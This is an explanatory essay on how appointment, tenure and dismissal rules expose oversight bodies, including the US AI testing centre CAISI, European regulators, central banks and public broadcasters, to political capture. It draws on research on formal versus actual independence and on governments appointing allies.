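# Appointment procedures that protect AI oversight bodies from political capture

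## What political capture is and how appointments can cause it

An appointment procedure is the set of rules that determines who runs a public body, how long they serve, and who can remove them. These rules matter most for oversight bodies, which test, regulate or audit others and are supposed to follow their mandate, whatever those in power prefer. The US government's testing centre for advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had three heads between April and July 2026. The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, within days. Chris Fall resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, then took over as acting head, a temporary role filled without the full appointment procedure.

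Even the number of heads is disputed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Burns was hired and then fired, while The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that he was still in onboarding when the department picked Fall. The sequence also doesn't prove that anyone distorted the centre's judgement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. Three heads in four months could reflect disorganisation, or a government that wants its testers to find what suits it. Telling these apart requires a definition of political capture.

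### Capture by industry, capture by government

The word "capture" comes from the economics of regulation. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulators meant to keep an industry working fairly can come to serve that industry at the expense of consumers, a theory that Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2021) revisits on its fiftieth anniversary. Industry capture is control of an oversight body by the companies it oversees. A single appointment can cause it. *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), an essay from the British think tank Policy Exchange, treats the Interstate Commerce Commission as the archetype. The United States set up the commission in 1887 to regulate railroad prices. The railroads secured the chairmanship for a lawyer who had learnt the business by representing railroads, and the commission was soon coordinating the railroad cartel.

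Political capture is control of an oversight body by the government of the day for its own ends, against the body's mandate. Sources disagree about how it relates to capture by industry. Policy Exchange suggests that the two reinforce each other, because once ministers show that they will interfere, companies stop arguing with the regulator and go to the minister instead. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) draw the opposite conclusion from European evidence. They argue that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so they expect one that depends heavily on politicians to be fairly independent of industry. Both may be right, since a regulator controlled by a ministry can keep its distance from companies while the same companies get what they want from the ministry. ABC News found similar concerns about indirect industry influence among critics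 of the White House's growing closeness to CAISI, who worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry.

The reference to the mandate is the most important part of the definition, because governments influence oversight bodies all the time and often should. An elected government does not capture a regulator by asking the legislature to change the regulator's purpose, setting priorities where the statute allows, or closing a programme openly and taking the blame.

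The US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gives elected leaders much more control. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, had for-cause protection, which meant they could be dismissed only for listed reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Court struck down this protection and held that officials who wield executive power must be subject to at-will removal by the president, meaning dismissal for any reason or none. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, that this power keeps such officials answerable to the president, who in turn answers to the voters.

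That argument is strong, because voters have no control over a regulator whom no elected official can remove. But *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that both the dissent and Justice Gorsuch's concurrence suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without the independence that went with them. If so, a president who keeps the powers but removes the independence holds authority that Congress never meant to grant. In any case, the ruling concerns who may lawfully dismiss whom. A lawful dismissal can still be used to suppress a finding, which is capture in the sense used here.

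An appointee who shares the minister's opinions is not captured if they would still report a result that embarrasses the minister. The legal scholar Conti-Brown points out in *Independence and Institutional Design* that independence always describes a relationship, so one has to ask "independent from whom?", and that complete separation is impossible. On hard questions in central banking, experts disagree and the evidence alone cannot settle who is right, although central bankers insist that politics plays no part in their work. A government that chooses among qualified people is therefore also choosing among their views, whether it means to or not.

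### Two invented cases

Suppose a minister is appointing the head of an AI testing body. She chooses a computer scientist with ten years' experience of evaluating models, who also advised her party at the last election and shares her preference for light regulation. He meets the published criteria and the legislature approves him. He is a government-tied appointee, meaning someone with party, professional or personal ties to the government that made the appointment. There is no capture on these facts, but there is a risk of it. The risk would be greater if the minister had rewritten the criteria to fit him or had privately asked him to go easy on a favoured company.

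Now suppose a different minister's government plans to buy an AI model for its hospitals, and the head of the testing body publishes a report that the model failed a safety test. Within a week the minister dismisses her without giving reasons, and her replacement withdraws the report. This is capture, even if the statute allowed dismissal at will. If an outside review had shown that she botched the test and hid the error, replacing her would have served the body's mandate and would not have been capture. One can check such a case by asking whether the head would still have lost her job if the government had wanted the model to fail.

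Outsiders can rarely answer that question with confidence, because it depends on what the minister intended. Researchers instead count what they can see, such as party membership or departures after an election. Those counts include the honest ally from the first case but miss the frightened neutral appointee who has no party ties and never publishes anything awkward. They measure exposure to capture better than capture itself.

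### What an executive can gain at each stage

An executive has something to gain at every stage of an appointment. Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a study of national audit offices that draws on interviews and surveys and extends its conclusions to regulators. Its sources include the heads of audit offices, who stand to benefit from stronger protections, so their accounts are better evidence of how political pressure works than of how common it is.

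*Eligibility* rules limit whom the executive can appoint before anyone is nominated. If the law sets few requirements, the executive can choose party colleagues and former staff. In several countries, people OECD/IDI consulted said that heads of audit offices often lacked long experience of the institution, which made their appointments look political whether or not they were. Strict criteria protect against this, but a government can write a criterion narrowly enough to exclude a particular critic.

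Whoever nominates candidates probably has most of the power over an appointment, because an institution that can only approve or reject those candidates cannot consider anyone else. The appointing authority, meaning the person or institution with the legal power to fill the post, is usually part of the executive. This was true for most of the 48 regulators in the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016). If the government publishes neither its selection criteria nor the reasons for its choice, it can select for loyalty without anyone being able to show that it did.

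*Approval* by a second institution, usually the legislature, is called confirmation. It can stop a bad nominee, but it can also let a government with a safe majority make its choice look legitimate at almost no political risk, and at even less if the vote takes place in closed session. Without such a majority, the executive may bargain. OECD/IDI found that when all the seats on a governing board are filled at the same time, parties tend to share them out by quota, so the government gets its loyalists by conceding some seats to the opposition.

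The length and timing of terms can also expose an oversight body to capture. A short term keeps the head aware of the next appointment decision because it comes sooner, and a term that follows the electoral cycle lets each new government install its own person. Policy Exchange noted in 2013 that some recent appointments to the boards of British regulators had been for shorter terms, while ministers had become more involved in choosing non-executive members.

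*Renewal* requires the least effort of all, because a head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, even if no minister asks for anything. Several audit heads told OECD/IDI that the authorities who appointed them tacitly expected loyalty afterwards, and the hope of reappointment makes that expectation harder to ignore. Even a head who never gives in will be suspected of doing so, which damages the body's credibility.

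*Dismissal* lets a politician remove the head of an oversight body and warn the next one. Threatening dismissal may work better than carrying it out. Where the law states the grounds for it vaguely, a politician can hint at dismissal in private and get an audit plan or test schedule changed without a dismissal that anyone could count.

The last route to capture is the *vacancy*, which can be useful because it looks like neglect. An acting head may want the permanent job, or may owe the temporary one to a minister who can end it at any time. If the law requires a board to have a quorum, a minimum number of members present, empty seats can stop its work altogether. The Congressional Research Service discusses how the Senate can use this as leverage by withholding its consent to nominees, but a president can do the same by nominating no one. Vacancies can also affect many posts at once. Scientific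 American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* counted 16 of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, without a permanent director. The NIH is not an oversight body, but the mechanism is the same.

A rule that limits political influence at one of these stages is likely to increase attempts to exert it at another. For example, an executive that faces a hostile legislature at the approval stage has more reason to rely on acting heads, and one that cannot dismiss officials has more reason to insist on short terms.

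### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from politicians that a body's statute gives it. Actual independence, often called de facto independence, is how far the body decides without political interference in practice. Gilardi developed the standard index of formal independence from earlier indices for central banks. It starts with the stages just described: length of term, who appoints the head, whether the head can lose the post early, whether the term is renewable, and whether the head may hold another public office. It also covers the body's obligations to politicians, its finances and organisation, and its powers. To assess actual independence, Gilardi and Maggetti look at factors such as the partisanship of nominations, how often officials and politicians meet or swap jobs, and how much politicians influence the budget.

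A regulator's scores for formal and actual independence can differ. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. For example, Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator seemed less so. Statutes still matter. OECD/IDI asked 50 audit offices what interfered with their independence and what strengthened it. Legal factors made up 57 per cent of the interfering factors they named, while informal ones, such as reputation and working relationships, made up 58 per cent of the strengthening factors. One interpretation is that bad laws weaken independence more than good laws strengthen it. However, these are the perceptions of a small group, and the gap is modest.

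A government can also put pressure on an oversight body without interfering with its leaders. OECD guidance on the independence of regulators lists the independence of leaders as one of five dimensions, alongside a clear role, transparency and accountability, finance, and the behaviour of staff. Money is the obvious means of pressure. In the OECD's 2016 survey, 88 per cent of regulators received their budget a year at a time, which gives the government a yearly chance to show displeasure. Among the 166 audit offices in a 2023 survey that OECD/IDI cite, 44 per cent reported interference in their budget process, whereas 10 per cent of heads reported undue interference in their own work. Fewer than half of the offices had full access to the information they needed, and 14 per cent had no freedom to publish.

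CAISI illustrates several of these channels. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These pressures don't require a new director, but the director decides whether to protest about the budget, refuse the informal reporting line or publish anyway, which is a good reason to care about how the director is appointed.

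### What governments want from four kinds of body

A government's temptation to capture a body varies with what the body decides. Governments have long wanted to influence the judgement of public broadcasters too. Broadcasters are not oversight bodies in the strict sense, but there is an extensive record of appointments to them.

| Body | What it decides | Why a government might want to influence it |
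|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Interest rates and, in many countries, rules for banks | Cheap credit before an election; cheaper public borrowing |
| Public broadcaster | What its news programmes cover, and who edits them | Friendly coverage; less airtime for scandals |
| Nuclear regulator | Whether a reactor may open, keep running or must close | Electricity on schedule or, where the government has promised to end nuclear power, early closure |
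| AI institute | Which advanced models to test, how, and what to publish | Results that suit its industrial policy, its own purchases or a quarrel with a company |

US law now treats the top row as a special case. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts appealed to the Founders' belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). He also cited the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country last went without a central bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that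 influence monetary policy should have the exemption.

A government may have a motive to push an AI institute toward either harsher or milder findings. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, and the company took them offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes both a security concern and ill will between the two sides. Anthropic had also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, which The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) mentions in explaining why Burns's appointment would have been significant. The Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, also houses CAISI and chooses its director. A government in that position could benefit from a harsh test result about one company and a mild one about its rival.

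## Whether legal protections keep government allies out

In December 2006 Portugal's energy regulator proposed letting electricity network tariffs rise by up to 16 per cent, but the socialist government limited the rise to 6 per cent by decree. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest the same day. The government dismissed him immediately, which stopped him from appearing before a parliamentary committee, and two weeks later it appointed an economics professor who had served in earlier socialist governments. Ennser-Jedenastik introduces *Credibility vs. Control*, a study of how long the heads of regulators keep their jobs, with this episode.

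Studies of European regulators and of central banks around the world suggest that legal protections make the head of an oversight body harder to remove but don't stop governments from appointing allies, and may even encourage it. These protections include longer terms, a role for more than one institution in the choice, and narrow grounds for dismissal. How reliable the findings are depends on how the researchers measured independence, because every measure misses something.

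### Scoring a statute

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 West European countries on an index of formal independence that runs from 0 to 1. The index averages the scores from five blocks of questions. Two blocks contain the same six questions, one about the regulator's head and the other about its board members. The table shows the score for each answer and applies the scores to an invented regulator where the cabinet appoints the head and the board members.

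| Question | Score for each answer | Invented head | Invented board |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | Over 8 years 1; 6 to 8 years 0.8; 5 years 0.6; 4 years 0.4; under 4 years or at the appointer's discretion 0.2; no fixed term 0 | 6 years: 0.80 | 6 years: 0.80 |
| Who appoints? | The board (for a head) or the head (for a board) 1; parliament and government together 0.75; parliament 0.5; the government collectively 0.25; one or two ministers 0 | Cabinet: 0.25 | Cabinet: 0.25 |
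| When is dismissal possible? | Never 1; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67; no specific rule 0.33; at the appointer's discretion 0 | Reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 | Reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Is another government office allowed? | No 1; with the government's permission 0.5; yes, or no specific rule 0 | No: 1.00 | No: 1.00 |
| Is the term renewable? | No 1; once 0.5; more than once 0 | Once: 0.50 | No: 1.00 |
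| Is independence a formal requirement for the post? | Yes 1; no 0 | Yes: 1.00 | No: 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The two blocks together average 0.66. The other three blocks cover matters beyond appointments, including funding. A regulator funded by fees from the companies it oversees scores higher than one funded by government grants, which makes sense in a measure of independence from politicians but would be an odd way to measure protection against industry capture. The highest score for any real regulator was 0.83, and about a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

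Some of the scores are based on guesswork. The index gives a higher score when parliament appoints the head than when the cabinet does, although in a parliamentary system the same parties usually control both. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) tested which of the index's questions seemed to measure the same underlying quality. The questions about who appoints did not, so Hanretty and Koop left them out of their own version of the index. This is a problem for anyone designing an appointment procedure, because the choice of appointing authority is one of the first decisions to make.

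### Counting departures

To see what happens in practice, Hanretty and Koop used two measures from research on central banks. Hanretty had also applied these measures to public broadcasters. The turnover rate is one divided by the average tenure of a body's heads in years, so a body whose heads last five years on average has a rate of 0.2. The vulnerability rate is the share of changes of government after which a body gets a new head within six months. Any election, new prime minister or change in the parties in power counts as a change of government.

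Suppose the invented regulator is 24 years old and has had three heads. Adler served five years and left because of illness. Brandt served seven and left for a university post, four months after an election. Costa, an old friend of the prime minister, has done whatever ministers asked and has just finished two full terms, totaling twelve years, under the same governing party. Average tenure is eight years, which gives a turnover rate of 1/8, or 0.125. The government has changed five times, and a new head soon followed one of those changes, which gives a vulnerability rate of 1/5, or 0.20.

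Hanretty and Koop convert each rate to its distance from the average in standard deviations, take the mean of the two, and subtract it from 1. An average regulator therefore scores 1, and a higher score means more actual independence. Among their 87 regulators, turnover averaged 0.19 (standard deviation 0.12) and vulnerability averaged 0.09 (standard deviation 0.14). The invented regulator is 0.54 standard deviations below average on turnover and 0.79 above average on vulnerability, so its combined score is 0.88, slightly below average.

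The score is about right, but for the wrong reasons. Brandt's move to a university counts against the regulator even though it had nothing to do with politics, while Costa's obedience counts in its favour because he stayed so long. If Costa had defied the minister after two years and lost his job, and two successors had then served five years each, the regulator would look less independent because of his defiance, with average tenure falling to 4.8 years and the turnover rate rising to 0.21.

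Hanretty and Koop checked for this problem. Only 26 heads in their data had served twelve years or more, and 18 of those ran regulators with a vulnerability rate of zero. The biographies of the other eight showed no sign of subservience. Gordon Borrie, for example, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour. The check is reassuring for countries where power changes hands, but less so where one party keeps winning, because each of its election wins still counts as a change of government that the head survived.

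The rates do reflect one kind of pressure that a list of dismissals would miss. Clear dismissals were rare in Hanretty and Koop's data, since most heads in trouble resigned before anyone could dismiss them. By far the largest group of political departures was heads whom the government declined to reappoint when their terms ended. The chairman of Portugal's competition authority lost his post this way after disputes with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities.

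### Counting allies

The alternative is to look at who gets the job. For his studies of regulators, Ennser-Jedenastik searched annual reports, press archives and professional networking sites for party ties. He counted anyone who had held public or party office, stood as a party's candidate, worked as an aide to its politicians or been a member, and a few people the media described as close to a party. This method would miss Costa if his friendship with the prime minister never led to a formal party tie.

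Experts may know when an appointee is a friend of the government. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, asked academic economists whether each governor of their country's central bank had been politically independent at the time of appointment. They subtracted the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers, divided by the total number of answers, and classed the governor as independent if the result was above zero. If two economists say yes, one says no and two don't know, the result is 1/5, or 0.2, and the governor counts as independent just as if all five had said yes. The economists were answering in 2020 about appointments going back to 1985, so what a governor did in office could easily have affected their memory of how independent the appointment had looked.

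### More protection, more allies

Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 appointments between 1996 and 2013 to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries, covering competition, financial markets, telecoms, energy, food safety, medicines and the environment. He measured formal independence by averaging the two blocks of Gilardi's index that deal with heads and boards and multiplying by 100, then divided the appointments into fifths by this score. The share of appointees with ties to a party in government was 14 per cent in the least independent fifth, 20, 22 and 21 per cent in the next three, and 35 per cent in the most independent fifth. The invented regulator scores 66, which would put it in the most independent fifth, where scores start at 64.

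Countries differ widely in how much party patronage they tolerate. Half of the appointees in Austria had ties to the government, and none in Denmark or Finland did. Ennser-Jedenastik therefore used a statistical model that accounts for differences between countries and individual regulators, as well as the regulator's size and age, the strength of the rule of law and the year. Each extra point of formal independence raised the odds of a government-tied appointee by about 3 per cent. The estimated probability rose from 3 per cent at a score of 0 to 26 per cent at 87, the highest score. These probabilities are lower than the raw shares partly because they describe a typical appointee, who is a board member or deputy rather than the head.

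For chief executives the odds were nearly three times higher, but tripling the odds less than triples the probability. If a board member has a 20 per cent chance of being a government ally, the odds are 1 to 4. Tripling them gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent.

Ennser-Jedenastik argues that politicians who give up formal control try to regain it through the person they appoint. Political scientists have long argued that politicians give more freedom to officials who share their preferences. Ennser-Jedenastik argues the reverse, that politicians have more reason to appoint someone who shares their preferences once the law has given the official that freedom. The figures for chief executives fit this explanation, since an ally is most useful in the most powerful post, although the top job is also the best reward for a loyal supporter. He also mentions less calculating explanations.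 Where ministers cannot easily place allies in the civil service, independent regulators may be the next best source of jobs, and fewer people may be watching who fills them.

His earlier study, published in 2015, casts some doubt on the result. It covered about 300 heads of regulators between 2000 and 2013, but not deputies or board members. In the third of cases with the least formal independence, 20 per cent of heads had ties to the government. The share was 29 per cent in the middle third and 23 per cent in the most independent third, and the differences were not statistically significant. Ennser-Jedenastik concluded then that governments were not using appointments on any large scale to make up for lost influence. The later study deserves more weight because it has more appointments and better controls. But board members and deputies may account for much of the rise it found, or the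 pattern among heads may appear only after controlling for differences between countries. The evidence that strong statutes lead governments to appoint more allies as heads is therefore weaker than the 2016 figures suggest.

### Harder to remove

The 2015 study mainly examined what happens after appointment. In a regulator with average formal independence, a head with ties to an opposition party was 3.8 times as likely as a non-partisan head to lose the job one year after appointment. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and the difference had disappeared after about four and a half years. In regulators that scored above 49 out of 100 for formal independence, the study found no detectable difference even in the first year. The law seems to protect the people a new government would most like to remove. However, only 32 of the heads had opposition ties when they were appointed,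 so these results rest on a small number of cases.

Heads of more independent regulators were at first slightly more likely to leave than other heads. They became clearly less likely to leave only after six and a half years. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that powerful independent regulators may attract more attention from politicians and the media early in a head's term.

Hanretty and Koop reach a similar conclusion about regulators as a whole, using their combined score for 87 of them in 17 countries. In the raw figures, formal and actual independence are almost uncorrelated (0.03). A relationship appears only after controlling for the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to act. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence is then associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence. A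 one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, is associated with an increase roughly twice as large.

Two other findings help explain why the raw correlation is so weak. Ennser-Jedenastik finds that formal independence tends to be higher where the rule of law is weaker, and Gilardi finds the same where there are fewer veto players. Strong statutes are therefore most common where politicians can most easily get round them. A statute can do little by itself. In Greece, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election. Hanretty and Koop estimate that making that regulator as independent in practice as its German counterpart would take both the third-strongest statute in their sample and rule of law as strong as Norway's.

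The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop extended the window for a new head from six months to nine or twelve, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed even the loosest common threshold for statistical significance.

### How the findings fit together

These studies look at different moments in an appointment, and the same law can lead ministers to appoint more allies while also protecting more heads with ties to the opposition. A minister who can dismiss the head of a regulator at will can correct a bad choice the next month, so she can risk appointing an outsider. If the law gives the head a six-year term and narrow grounds for dismissal, she has good reason to check a candidate's loyalty first. If her party then loses the next election, her ally becomes a head with ties to the opposition, and the same law prevents the new minister from removing him.

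Hanretty and Koop's rates measure how often regulators' heads are replaced, but not whether those heads were government allies. An ally who serves out a long term lowers the turnover rate, so some of the gain in actual independence that they attribute to the law may come from loyal heads whom nobody wanted to remove. Costa's regulator would score well on both Gilardi's index and turnover despite having an obedient head for twelve years.

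If this account is right, protection against dismissal does little to stop a government from appointing its allies, but a good deal to stop the next government from replacing them with its own. In a country where power rarely changes hands, the governing party can therefore appoint allies who are then protected from dismissal.

### Central banks

Central banks are a harder test, because many countries have rewritten their laws to make them independent. Ioannidou and colleagues studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They ran a survey, which drew 262 responses, checked each governor's biography for ties to the executive, and searched the English-language press for reports that the appointment was political. Each governor's score is the average of three yes-or-no tests, from 0 if the governor looks political on all three to 1 if the governor looks independent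 on all three. The mean score was 0.55. Ideological agreement with the ruling party was by far the most common tie, at 45 per cent of appointments, though the researchers accept that it need not imply loyalty.

The legal independence of central banks rose sharply from the late 1990s, but the independence of their governors hardly changed. Countries that strengthened their central bank laws did not then appoint more independent governors. The researchers also found no gain when they looked separately at the rules on governors' appointment, term and dismissal, which address the problem most directly. The result was the same in rich and poor countries, with the euro area excluded, and on each of the three tests separately.

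It did matter whether the central bank had the power to set monetary policy, as the Bank of England has had since 1998. Stronger protection for a governor had no clear relation to who got the job until the bank gained that power, after which it went with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues call this shift of pressure from one route to another a "seesaw effect", a term they take from earlier work on reform. It fits the European pattern well, since there is little point in placing an ally in a job that carries no power. However, they warn against attributing the shift to monetary policy powers alone, because several reforms tend to happen together. The link between protection and political appointments was strongest for reforms that gave central banks control over their own finances.

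The pattern weakened when a country was preparing to join the European Union or was under a lending programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In both cases an outside institution can withhold something the government badly wants, so the government has more to lose by appointing an ally. The IMF exception is difficult to interpret. *Transforming Sympathetic Interlocutors into Veto Players* (2021), a European Central Bank working paper covering up to 124 countries, shows that the IMF attaches conditions about central bank independence mainly to loans for countries that have few checks and balances, have less independent central banks and tend to finance public debt by creating money. These countries are in trouble, and their governments might choose a respected governor to calm creditors even without prompting from the IMF.

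In the IMF working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) used news coverage to classify 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They classed a change as political if short-term politics explained either the old governor's exit or the choice of the new one, and they excluded departures over personal scandals. They classed 38 per cent of the changes as political, with a share of 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 years for those who left routinely.

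Political transitions cluster in a few countries. In four emerging markets they made up at least three-quarters of all changes of governor, while eleven of the 28 central banks had none. Bolhuis and colleagues found that the strength of a central bank's legal independence barely predicted which group its country belonged to. Governors who took office in political transitions were less likely to have a doctorate or to have risen through the bank, and 30 per cent of them were members of a political party when they started, compared with 4 per cent after routine transitions.

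The classification takes a lot of judgement. Three authors read the articles, knowing what had happened to each economy afterwards. Their definition would also put a new government that replaces its predecessor's loyalist with someone better in the same category as one that removes a good governor for resisting it. In 2015 Argentina's incoming president, Mauricio Macri, said that the sitting governor was unqualified and nominated a replacement, and the paper gives this as a clear case of political pressure.

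### Whether allies change the results

Keeping allies out matters because, in central banking, they seem to do the job less well than other appointees. Bolhuis and colleagues found that after a political transition was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation and expected inflation rose, and economic growth picked up for a while. That is roughly what a government hoping for cheap credit before an election would want. Interest rates did not change comparably after routine transitions. Professional forecasters expected a routinely appointed governor to raise interest rates by about 0.73 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation, and a political appointee by only about 0.5.

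The damage was greatest when the new governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. Longer-term inflation expectations then rose by about one percentage point more over two years than in comparable cases. They did not rise after the political appointment of an orthodox governor. The estimates for inflation have wide margins of error, but this difference suggests that an ally's views matter as well as their ties to the government.

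Simple turnover is a poor guide partly because it combines different kinds of change. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), as summarised by Bolhuis and colleagues, found that early removals and replacements by government allies raised inflation, whereas routine changes at the end of a governor's term did not. The IMF paper also cites work by Ennser-Jedenastik showing that governors affiliated with the party in power stay in office longer. Low turnover can therefore occur because governors are well protected or because they do what the government wants.

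Ioannidou and colleagues find that countries with more independent central bank governors had lower inflation and were less likely to suffer a sovereign debt crisis. Inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower when a governor's independence score was one standard deviation higher. The association with inflation disappeared where the central bank had an explicit inflation target, which suggests that a public target anyone can check leaves a governor less room to do favours.

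Other research finds benefits from legal independence. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and concluded that reforms which increased independence improved both monetary discipline and credibility. Koop and Hanretty compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. These results are compatible with the evidence on appointments. A law that forbids a central bank to lend to the government constrains any head, including a government ally, even if it doesn't affect who gets the job. Legal independence may be more useful for limiting what a head can be made to do than for improving who becomes head.

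### What causes what

All of these studies compare countries or bodies whose laws politicians chose for reasons that may also affect whom they appoint. Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence in countries where governments with different preferences often replaced each other. He quotes an account of British telecoms reform under Margaret Thatcher, according to which Conservative leaders wanted independent regulators that Labour could not easily capture. A government that expects to lose power has a reason to write a strong statute and an equally good reason to appoint allies before it leaves office. If it does both, the statute and the appointments both result from its fear of losing the election, rather than one causing the other.

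Political appointments could also lead to stronger laws, because a country known for patronage has more need to reassure investors. Ennser-Jedenastik makes this less likely by showing that the relation also holds within countries, but he cannot rule it out. Ioannidou and colleagues tried to isolate reforms that a government had not chosen purely for domestic reasons. They used reforms in neighbouring countries to predict each country's own, on the theory that such laws spread by imitation, and still found no improvement in appointments. They admit that an economic shock across a whole region could influence both a country's laws and its choice of governors.

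The same difficulty affects the evidence on results. Governments may appoint allies because inflation is already high or debts are pressing, so high inflation after an appointment may not be caused by the ally. Bolhuis and colleagues allowed for economic conditions before each transition and saw no sign that inflation or interest rates were already diverging. But exchange rates were already diverging, which suggests that investors had noticed something before the announcement.

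Even a perfect answer about legal independence in general would not tell a designer which rules to choose, because the indices add up rules that do different things. Two regulators could differ in two rules and still get the same score on Gilardi's index. Suppose one gives its head a single non-renewable term but lets the minister dismiss him at will, while the other forbids dismissal but lets the minister renew the term as often as she likes. Each earns 1 for one rule and 0 for the other. Yet the first head has to worry about losing the job throughout the term, while the second has to worry only as the term runs out.

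It is hard to separate the effects of individual rules statistically, because laws that protect heads in one way usually protect them in others. In Ennser-Jedenastik's data, the scores for heads and for boards have a correlation of 0.84. Hanretty and Koop weight each question separately, giving a ban on holding other public offices nearly three times the weight of the rule on dismissal. But these weights measure only how well each question identifies a statute that is strong overall, not how well each rule keeps politicians out.

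A better test would be a case in which only one rule changed. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* comes close, because it removed protection against dismissal from members of many US agencies without changing the length of their terms or the need for Senate confirmation. If the argument about the careful minister is right, presidents should now care less about loyalty when they appoint these officials, because they can dismiss them at will.

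## Who nominates and who approves: the record of public broadcasters

Since 1996 Hungary has tried three ways of choosing the people who oversee its broadcasters. At first each group in parliament nominated one member, and the parties traded favours. From 2010 parliament elected the members by a two-thirds vote, and one party filled every seat. In 2026 a new government set up a supervisory board with three seats each for the governing party, the opposition and media organisations. Two months after the first members took their oaths, the opposition's three seats were still empty.

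Hanretty and Koop's index does not cover who appoints members. Broadcaster histories like this one fill that gap by showing how politicians respond when a country changes the selector, meaning the person or institution that picks the members.

### Seven selectors

Many real procedures combine two or three of these.

| Who chooses | How this should protect the body | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One minister | Voters know whom to blame for a bad choice | Voters don't notice, or the minister gains more from loyalty than a bad choice costs |
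| A minister, after an open competition | A panel screens out unsuitable candidates | The minister picks the panel, or signals a favourite before others apply |
| A legislature, by simple majority | A public vote exposes a weak nominee | The government controls the majority |
| A legislature, by supermajority | The government needs opposition votes | One party holds the supermajority, the parties share out the seats, or deadlock keeps the old members in place |
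| Several institutions, each with its own seats | No single institution can fill a majority | One party controls several of them, or one institution can veto the others' choices |
| Civil society groups | The members do not compete for political office | The government decides which groups qualify, funds them, or picks among their candidates |
| The board itself | Politicians have no part in the choice | The existing members share a loyalty and choose successors like themselves |

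A single appointer is the easiest to hold to account, which is essentially Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Slaughter*. In 2026 a French committee of inquiry proposed that the president appoint the heads of public broadcasters, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. France had already tried this between 2009 and 2013. The argument is harder to apply to a broadcaster because the appointee runs the newsroom that reports on the president, and voters rely partly on that newsroom to judge the president's performance.

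A simple-majority vote adds little protection in a parliamentary system but can be a real obstacle to capture in a presidential one, where a party other than the president's may control the legislature.

### Whether the law matters for broadcasters

Hanretty (2010), in *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters*, compared 36 broadcasters around the world. He found that legal independence explained much of their actual independence once he took account of the size of the market for news. Polarisation between parties and partisanship in the civil service, which earlier writers had stressed, had no significant effect.

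Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, traced the influence of news market size through the histories of six European broadcasters, including the BBC and Italy's RAI. In large markets, a new broadcaster could draw on journalists' existing experience, adopt the house style of the press agencies and learn from journalists' associations. Broadcasters in small markets had less experience to draw on, and their journalism attracted political intervention. This suggests that a profession with its own standards gives a body protection that appointment rules cannot provide.

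The result is more encouraging than the one for regulators. But Hanretty again relied on the turnover of chief executives, which makes a broadcaster with an obedient chief executive look more independent than it is. He also treated legal independence as a whole, so the study cannot show which selector works best.

### A competition that a minister decides

Under the royal charter of 2017, the BBC's board has fourteen members. The government chooses the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board fills the other nine seats, including that of the director-general, who runs the BBC. The government's appointees are well short of a majority, but they include the chair, who leads the board when it appoints or dismisses the director-general.

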